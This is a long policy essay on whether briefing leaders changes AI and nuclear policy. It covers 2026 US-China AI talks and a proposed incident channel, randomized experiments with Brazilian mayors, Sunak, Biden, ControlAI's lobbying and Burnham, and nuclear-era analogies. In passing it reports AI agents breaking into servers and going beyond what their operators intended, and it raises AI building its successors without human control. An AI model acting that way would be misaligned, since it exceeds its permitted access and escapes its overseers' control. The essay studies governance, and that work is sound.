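Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes no new agreement on AI, although it does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for stable relations. According to Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

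The main American account is an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" by AI. A moment later he narrowed this to "major military actions", and then to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own targets within a battle would break the first version but might comply with the other two if an officer had approved the operation.

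Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it, since the Chinese account never mentions military AI. The claim may still be true, because governments often leave sensitive subjects out of such accounts, and Biden and Xi had already agreed on a similar rule for nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to "minimum guardrails", a phrase that doesn't appear in Xinhua's account either. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

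It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On October 8, Mao Ning had no date for it and referred a reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*). Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round. The presidents' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it can't have left much time for comparing safety tests.

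### What is still undefined about the incident channel?

Bessent wanted a channel through which the United States and China could promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The accounts of the meeting did not provide these details either.

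In September the United States proposed alerts for threats to national security, but the White House's announcement referred only to "incidents". The July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed Amodei, might not have counted as a national security threat even if the servers had been Chinese. A high threshold for alerts would exclude the small accidents that could help both governments see what was coming, while a low one could overload the channel with routine hacking reports.

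Somebody who understands AI would need to be available at any hour, because a swarm of agents could spread much faster than a diplomat could arrange a meeting. An American official could warn Beijing only after learning of an incident, and the developer would often know first. State laws let developers wait days before reporting an incident, so the warning could arrive too late unless companies told the federal government much sooner.

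In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The United States and China have published no similar agreement requiring them to notify each other of AI incidents. Without that requirement, each government would be tempted to keep quiet about an accident, because reporting it would reveal what its models can do and that it had failed to control them. The two governments have also not said whether the country that caused an incident must shut the model down, share technical details or help repair the damage.

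The governments may have settled some of these details in private. It would be sensible to keep phone numbers and staff secret, but a secret threshold would be less useful because the companies would not know which incidents to report.

### Did disagreement about the danger keep the agreements small?

Washington and Beijing can cooperate without agreeing on the risk of extinction. Trump called the danger a hoax on September 14, and less than two weeks later his government announced the incident channel. In the race-or-pace game, a state that sees only a small risk refuses to slow down. But a warning channel requires almost no sacrifice and doesn't threaten anyone's lead. Even a skeptic about loss of control might want one, because an AI agent's attack could look like a deliberate act of war.

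The Biden years also suggest that leaders' beliefs about AI don't alone determine what governments agree to. Some of Biden's senior advisers expected AGI within a few years, and his government signed the Bletchley Declaration, yet he achieved less with China on AI than Trump did, at least on paper. Biden did have only two months left in office when he and Xi made their nuclear statement, and models were much weaker then. Mythos probably helped Trump's officials more than their beliefs about superintelligence did, because it gave both governments an obvious danger to discuss.

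The best evidence that disagreement limits the talks is how each side describes human control. Xi said in both September and November that AI in general must remain under human control. Bessent similarly called for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" in his November 10 speech, but the only agreement he reported from Shenzhen was about military decisions. A president who feared losing control of AI could have taken up Xi's broader wording and asked what China would do to put it into practice, such as letting inspectors watch the training of its largest models. Trump has not publicly done this, so nobody knows whether Xi means what he said. China might well refuse inspectors, in which case American disbelief would have mattered less than it seems.

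Disbelief in developers' risk warnings can explain the choice of topics better than it explains the missing details. Bessent supports the incident channel and seems to think it is useful, so disbelief does not obviously explain why his government left the threshold undefined. The two sides had also spent only about two months working on it. Distrust, slow bureaucracies and other disputes are more likely causes.

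Chips are the most serious of those disputes. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chinese leaders could see a safety agreement that left these limits in place as a way to make the American lead permanent. The two presidents would still have to agree on who could buy the chips, even if both feared that AI could cause human extinction.

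Trade could help or hinder agreement on AI. Ng reports that the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. She quotes George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought they might start with easier subjects, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust. If he is right, they may leave AI until later. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain the improved relationship, so the presidents may not get to AI at all.

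General hostility can't be the whole explanation, because the same two governments agreed on tons of coal and billions of dollars in tariff cuts. Breaking those promises wouldn't put either country in danger, and they are much easier to verify than restraint on frontier AI, where a government that trusted a cheating rival could endanger its own country. If both presidents feared the technology, they would have a stronger reason to look for a way to verify restraint, but they would still have to find one.

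## Does informing officials change what they decide?

If officials discount AI warnings because they don't understand the technology, better information should change their decisions. The information would have to change what officials believe, and those beliefs would have to change what they do. Randomized experiments support both steps for cheap, well-tested policies. For AI, the evidence is limited to a handful of cases in which leaders learned more about the technology, and in each case much else was changing too.

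### Tax letters in Brazil

The strongest evidence comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, run with a nonpartisan association of municipalities, that covered 2,150 local governments. In the larger one, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue.

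The instructor described several studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. In Peru, a simple letter raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The mayors saw a sample letter and took home a short summary of the research.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to come. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, so that differences between mayors who attend such sessions and those who don't wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the session. They then scaled up the result to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. Between 15 and 24 months after the session, interviewers who didn't know which group a municipality belonged to phoned mayors and tax officials and asked whether their municipality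 sent reminders.

About 32% of the uninvited municipalities sent reminder letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. If the municipalities that attended were otherwise typical, about 32 of every 100 would have sent letters anyway, ten sent them because of the session, and 58 still didn't. Most invited mayors did not attend, so 100 invitations led to only about four more municipalities sending letters.

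The session also changed beliefs. More than a year later, officials whose mayors had attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to the research figure. This was true even of tax officials, so the information had spread inside town halls. It is less certain that the new beliefs caused the new policy. Some mayors may have just learned that such letters existed, or started focusing more on unpaid taxes. The focus on unpaid taxes looks like the weaker explanation, because mayors who attended were no more likely to offer financial rewards for paying on time.

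### How officials weigh new evidence

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a program for young children would raise test scores. They then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their guesses about a third of the way toward the study's result, and further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change theirs.

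Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined this process more closely. They recruited government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each participant spread probabilities over the possible effects of a development program, saw new results, and then did the same again. Vivalt and Coville varied the results and their precision at random, and compared the participants' answers with what Bayes' rule recommends:

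new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school attendance by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds 8 points. If the study's standard error is also 2, *k* is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the official should now expect 6 points. If the standard error is 6, *k* is 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1 and the official should expect only 4.4.

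Participants departed from the rule by raising their expectations more after good news than they lowered them after bad news, and by taking too little notice of how precise a result was. Together these biases could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a program than the evidence justified, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers had much the same biases as officials, but officials began with higher and more confident expectations, even though they knew less about the programs.

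Hjort and colleagues found no bias toward good news among Brazilian officials, but their estimate is so imprecise that good news could have carried nearly 50% more weight than bad news. If such a bias exists and extends to AI, officials would give more weight to a promise of economic growth than to a warning. This is only an analogy, since the participants were judging aid programs. Insensitivity to precision could instead help the people issuing warnings, because an official might treat a guess of "10%" as if somebody had measured it.

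Vivalt and Coville also found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, but a forecast of extinction has no sample size to report.

### What reaches legislators

In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of public opinion. An office may choose groups that already agree with it, so the groups may not have caused all of the distortion. Still, staff who misjudge voters on familiar issues could easily do the same on AI, where industry is a ready source of information.

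Correcting this kind of mistake can change votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent each district's results to a random half of the state's House members. Those who received the results were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted, even though the results contained no information about whether the proposal would work. People who want AI legislation might therefore get further by showing lawmakers what voters think than by explaining how an AI system could escape control.

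The closest experiment on AI itself measured legislators' interest rather than their votes. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Stories about AI engaged them about as well as expert information did. No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers briefed a random group of legislators on catastrophic AI risk and then followed their votes. The survey by Hatz and colleagues can't fill this gap, because ChatGPT reached all local officials at once and left no comparison group.

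### Why a forecast of catastrophe is different

The Brazilian mayors had an easy decision. They already wanted more tax revenue, several trials had shown that the letters worked, and a letter costs very little. A mayor could order the letters without anyone else's approval and drop them the next year if payments didn't rise. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly for these reasons, and they warn that officials may not act as readily on new beliefs when a policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

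An official considering a law to slow AI development has no trial evidence about losing control of superintelligence, and has to rely on arguments, smaller incidents and the judgment of experts who disagree. The law's drawbacks would come immediately, while its benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen, which voters won't see. A president who slows American companies also has to worry about what China will do. More than half of the mayors who attended a free session on a proven policy still didn't use it, so a briefing on AI risk will probably change policy less often, even when it persuades people.

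But the stakes are also much higher. An official who came to believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe would have much more reason to act than a mayor who learned about tax letters. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

### Britain's turn in 2023

The British government changed its emphasis within about ten weeks in 2023. In March it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

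| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on more powerful models |
| March 29 | The government publishes its white paper |
| April 24 | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models |
| May 1 | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public, along with his warnings |
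| May 24 | Sunak meets the three company heads |
| May 30 | AI scientists and executives publish the Statement on AI Risk |
| June 7 | Sunak announces the summit |

The government had begun to act on AI before Sunak met the company heads. The taskforce money came a month before the meeting, and the white paper had already mentioned existential risk from AGI as an unlikely danger to monitor. The statement issued after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed, and Sunak announced the summit exactly two weeks after the meeting, but this timing doesn't show that the company heads changed his mind.

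Britain would probably have done something similar without the meeting. Hinton's warnings and the Statement on AI Risk were in the newspapers, other governments were starting to discuss AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in the field. The meeting may have affected the timing, or made him more willing to talk about extinction in public. It did not persuade him to regulate the companies. His government kept the white paper's approach of relying on existing regulators.

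### How Biden became concerned

Joe Biden said in April 2023 that it remained "to be seen" whether AI was dangerous. The next month he dropped in on a White House meeting with AI company heads and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He met outside experts in San Francisco in June, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments in July. On October 30 he signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

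Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard that a few seconds of someone's voice were enough to make a convincing imitation. At Camp David, he had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed said the film gave Biden more to worry about.

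This account comes from one aide, who gave it while the White House was promoting the order. If it is accurate, demonstrations impressed Biden more than forecasts did, and most of what he saw concerned deception, not loss of control. The order only partly fits this account. It covered fraud, bias and jobs, but its testing requirement addressed much more severe risks that no one could have demonstrated to him. His staff probably added that requirement, since some of his advisers took AGI seriously.

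The White House had also published principles on AI and civil rights in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so some kind of order was likely regardless of what the president watched. His alarm may have broadened it or sped it up. The next president revoked the order.

Trump has had similar access to company heads, yet reached the opposite conclusion. The two presidents differ in party, advisers and much else, and the executives' message may have changed in the meantime. Even so, the contrast gives good reason to doubt that meeting worried experts is enough by itself to change what an official decides.

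### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, has been briefing lawmakers since late 2024, usually one at a time. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Britain, it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

The most detailed figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a favorable assessment co-written by members of a group that works with ControlAI. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, with about three staff working on the British parliament. The signers, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, made up about 9% of all British parliamentarians.

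Signers agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. On extinction, the statement only repeated that scientists and company heads had called it a global priority, so a signer could be quite unsure about extinction. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes a public stance as a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. Signing is better evidence of caring than of understanding, since a politician can sign a short statement without following the argument behind it.

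About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. This figure probably overstates the effect of the meetings because it leaves out everyone who ignored or declined the invitation. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who don't. The Brazilian experiment avoided this problem by including in its results the mayors who stayed away.

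The rate also can't account for all the signatures. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different undecided politician, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so dozens must have come before a meeting or without one.

ControlAI probably caused many of the signatures, though some of the politicians might have backed regulation anyway. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the summer's break-ins. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when the campaign began. A hundred British politicians seem unlikely to have taken up such an unusual cause within 14 months if nobody had asked them.

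However, lawmakers' support does not guarantee a change in government policy. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused. ControlAI had mostly persuaded people who did not control government policy. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

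Supporters also wanted different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, warned of an existential risk. But she also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development and wanted serious investment in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

### Burnham's change of position

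On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He called for international agreement on control, transparency, independent checks and public benefit, and hoped to turn it into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

Burnham's case is easier to examine than Sunak's because Burnham said what had prompted him. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits the AI Security Institute, conversations with AI companies, and other leaders. He read out part of a letter in which the institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He added that even some people in the laboratories were becoming worried.

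The letter can't have started the change. It arrived on Sunday, November 29, and Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. His AI minister had told Parliament on September 7 that the government was responding to incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had identified gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop dangerous systems.

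Britain was also facing AI-assisted cyberattacks. Burnham told the MPs that organizations had reported more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. The government suspected that AI had enabled a recent attack on the department that pays benefits and pensions. These attacks alone could explain the extra money for cyber defense, but not why Burnham talked about AI systems that build their successors without human control, which was the subject of the institute's letter. Expert advice probably widened his concern from hacking to include loss of control.

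According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he created a cabinet committee on AI, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to be open about risks. He did not announce binding limits, such as a law that would let ministers block a model. Agreement that AI was dangerous had not settled what to do about it. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

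Sunak's decision in 2023 mattered more in 2026 than it had at the time. His taskforce became the institute that wrote to Burnham, and Burnham thanked Sunak for it in front of the committee. Informing one prime minister had helped create a source that a later prime minister from a rival party trusted.

### When has information moved a decision?

Informing officials has worked best when they could act alone and easily. A mayor could send a letter, Sunak could call a summit, and Biden could sign an order. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament needed a majority or a sympathetic minister, and had neither. This is a reason to focus on briefing a few powerful people, but they are harder to reach and usually hear from industry too.

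New information also had more effect when it served something the leader already wanted. The mayors wanted revenue, Sunak wanted Britain to lead, and Burnham was about to chair the G20. Trump wants to beat China, so the information most likely to influence him would be evidence that a race could make America lose its lead, or its control.

A trusted source probably helps too, although none of these experiments varied who delivered the message. The Brazilian mayors heard the evidence at their own association's convention, and Burnham relied on a government institute. In the security interventions of 2026, American officials could check the models' capabilities themselves. Warnings that come only from the companies lack this advantage.

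Informing officials has not yet led any national government to accept a costly, binding limit on how fast frontier AI improves. California's SB 53, which followed an expert report, sets no such limit either. Two British prime ministers accepted that people might lose control of AI, and both responded with institutions, funding and diplomacy. They may have thought that limits set by Britain alone would achieve little, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. If so, more briefings would not change Britain's decision, but it might change if the United States or China made a credible offer to set limits too.

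## What happened when leaders came to understand earlier dangerous technologies?

Before Sunak and Burnham had to decide what to do about AI, other leaders faced similar choices about nuclear weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and gene splicing. Leaders who understood what an atomic bomb could do usually wanted one, and arsenals kept growing long after some of them had begun to fear nuclear war. Governments did agree to limit missile defenses and ozone-damaging chemicals, but restraint in those cases required fairly little sacrifice and other countries could check it.

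### A warning that helped start the bomb programs

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that an atomic bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) told the British government that such a bomb would probably destroy the center of a big city. They also warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

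They still urged Britain to start making the bomb as fast as possible. No shelter could protect people from it, so the best defense was to threaten an attacker with the same weapon. They thought Germany might already be building one, although they had no information that anyone there had even had the idea.

The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how Frisch and Peierls's warning reached Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on the science of air warfare. Tizard had a committee of physicists look into it, and the committee's 1941 report strongly influenced the American bomb program.

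Frisch and Peierls were right that the bomb was possible and terrible, but they underestimated how hard it would be to build. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to explode, roughly a hundred times their estimate. The German program never got far, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Nobody in London could have known that in 1940, and Britain was already at war with Germany, so building a deterrent was a reasonable precaution. Still, officials who believed a frightening forecast responded by trying to get the weapon first, which is also what supporters of an AI "Manhattan Project" want the US government to do.

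### Bohr's meeting with Churchill

Graham Farmelo argues in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* that Winston Churchill was better prepared for nuclear weapons than any other leader involved in their early development. Churchill had been writing about them in popular articles since 1927, and in 1933 he chaired a talk on splitting the atom. He should have been easy to persuade if knowing about a technology were enough.

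Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist advising the scientists building the atomic bomb, met Churchill in May 1944. Bohr thought that hiding the project from the Soviet Union, then an ally, would lead to an arms race after the war. DeGroot (2013) reports in *Politics or physics?* that Churchill asked his science adviser whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics, and insisted that the new weapon was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs".

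Franklin Roosevelt met Bohr in August 1944, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the atomic bomb project so that countries could agree on controls. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

Churchill knew a lot about the science but didn't accept that the bomb would change relations between states. DeGroot thinks Churchill resented being lectured on foreign affairs by a scientist and relied too much on an adviser who agreed with him. Bohr's proposal was also vague. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt that July did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing facilities. Telling Stalin might not have achieved much either, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

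Ten years later, Churchill took the hydrogen bomb much more seriously. Farmelo writes that in February 1954 Churchill read a report of an American congressman's speech that first made him understand how destructive the bomb was, and that he then pressed the American and Soviet leaders to meet him. The report probably strengthened a wish he already had, since Nikita Khrushchev recalled at a party meeting in January 1955 that Churchill had been "so terribly eager" for a summit in the spring of 1953 (the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955)). Churchill left office without getting his summit.

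### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at a Manhattan Project laboratory in Chicago warned in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States could not keep the basic physics secret or control all the world's uranium, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about as soon as the scientists had suggested.

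The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less likely to trust the United States when it later proposed international control. For officials who thought control was impossible and an arms race was coming anyway, the report argued that the United States should still delay showing that the bomb worked, so that its rivals would start later.

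The report came too late to have much chance of changing the decision. On June 1 the government's Interim Committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The experts also disagreed. Days after the report, four senior physicists on a government panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials wanted to use the bomb partly because they knew it could destroy a city.

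American leaders misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had told the government in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium it needed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many policymakers expected the monopoly to last for many years. Groves knew as much about building a bomb as anyone in government, so access to an expert did not guarantee a good forecast.

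### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government proposed giving up its atomic bombs in stages. In March a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which was mostly the work of Oppenheimer and other consultants. The report was meant as "a place to begin", but it was very ambitious.

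The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so that no state would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the authority existed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it much harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted to punish violators without letting the Soviet Union use its veto in the Security Council, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources before the United States gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their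 secret resources and their secret scientific progress, and that the plan asked them to reveal both at once.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made an equally one-sided counterproposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

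Better understanding would probably not have saved international control. David Holloway, who examined Soviet cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. In public, though, Stalin came to sound more cooperative. In October 1946 a Soviet scientist complained that his country appeared to oppose any verification, and about two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", while his bomb program continued.

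Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that better-informed policymaking would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed too much for Moscow to accept. If American officials had realized how short their monopoly would be, they might have offered fairer terms, but they would still have needed Stalin's agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a related lesson for AI from Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

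### Malenkov and the end of civilization

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew. Later that month Igor Kurchatov, who led the science of the Soviet bomb project, and three other senior physicists drafted an article that estimated around a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible everywhere on Earth. It called for a complete ban on military uses of atomic energy. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the draft in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994).

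On March 12 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that another world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Until then, Soviet leaders had always told Russians that such a war would destroy only capitalism (TIME's *THE COLD WAR*).

The physicists may not have persuaded Malenkov, because he spoke before they finished the draft. The draft mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests, the second on March 27, and the minister in charge of the atomic program sent it to Khrushchev on April 1. Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov had probably heard about its contents earlier, but news of fallout from the first test, which broke the day before his speech, could explain what he said just as well.

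Malenkov's rivals attacked him for his remark about nuclear war. By late April he was publicly promising that an atomic attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. The physicists' article never appeared. In February 1955 Khrushchev told party members that a phrase like "the end of civilization" would "demobilize people" (the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955)). The party removed Malenkov as prime minister that month. Its case against him included the remark, failures in agriculture, and his closeness to Lavrenti Beria, the executed secret police chief.

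Khrushchev soon took much the same view. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, his defense minister told President Eisenhower that he favored getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons. The next year the party replaced its doctrine that war was inevitable with one of "peaceful coexistence". A Western analyst who took Khrushchev's attack on Malenkov literally would have badly misjudged Khrushchev's own views.

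Khrushchev understood the danger of nuclear weapons but was not always cautious. He threatened Britain and France with missiles in 1956 and secretly put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that knowledge of the danger made the rivalry worse, because each side's fear of falling behind outweighed common sense. Their evidence is stronger that understanding and rivalry grew together than that one caused the other.

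The physicists' warnings may have had more effect on nuclear testing. In 1957 Andrei Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might eventually harm about 10,000 people. Khrushchev personally approved publication of Sakharov's articles on the subject, and in 1958 he announced a halt to Soviet tests. The halt didn't last, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Fallout was harming their own citizens, and each side could detect the other's explosions. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, and those continued.

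### Experts and the 1972 missile defense treaty

Political scientists call a network of experts an epistemic community when its members share knowledge and policy aims and governments consult them. Peter Haas introduced a collection of studies of such networks (Haas (1992), in *Introduction*). In one of the studies, Adler credits American arms-control experts with a key part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defenses against nuclear missiles (Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*).

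The experts mainly argued that missile defenses could make both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and the United States builds a system that can shoot down 500. The Soviet Union can restore its old threat by building 500 more. Both countries have then spent heavily, and in a crisis either may be more tempted to strike first. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. Kosygin was unconvinced and thought defending people was obviously moral, but five years later his government signed the treaty limiting missile defenses.

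Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives some credit to private meetings between Soviet and American scientists, such as the Pugwash conferences. Evangelista argues that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but that a leader who accepted an idea could change policy quickly because the system was so centralized. These meetings are a better precedent for persuading governments about AI than Bohr's single meeting with Churchill, because the argument spread through experts each government already trusted.

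The treaty had other causes. Missile defenses were expensive and didn't work well, Americans protested against sites near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear losing a contest in advanced technology. Satellites could detect the large radars and launchers, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. Adler describes the experts as several factions and stresses that politicians chose among their ideas. The experts probably helped leaders see a shared interest in limiting missile defenses, but the leaders also had good reasons not to want the systems. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

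### Did nuclear winter change Reagan and Gorbachev?

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the land. If the calculations were right, a country that launched a large nuclear attack might destroy itself even if nobody fired back. A Soviet team using its own model reached similar conclusions.

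In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan compared the possible effects of a nuclear war to the cold summer that followed a great volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to eliminate all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

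Nuclear winter research probably didn't change Reagan's views much. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in October 1983 he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". He also thought the danger supported his plan for a missile shield, which many of the scientists opposed. Gorbachev's claim is more direct, but he made it long afterwards, and he also needed to reduce military spending. By 1986 other researchers had found that the cooling might be much milder. There is little evidence that the research created either leader's convictions, though it may have strengthened them.

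### Ozone

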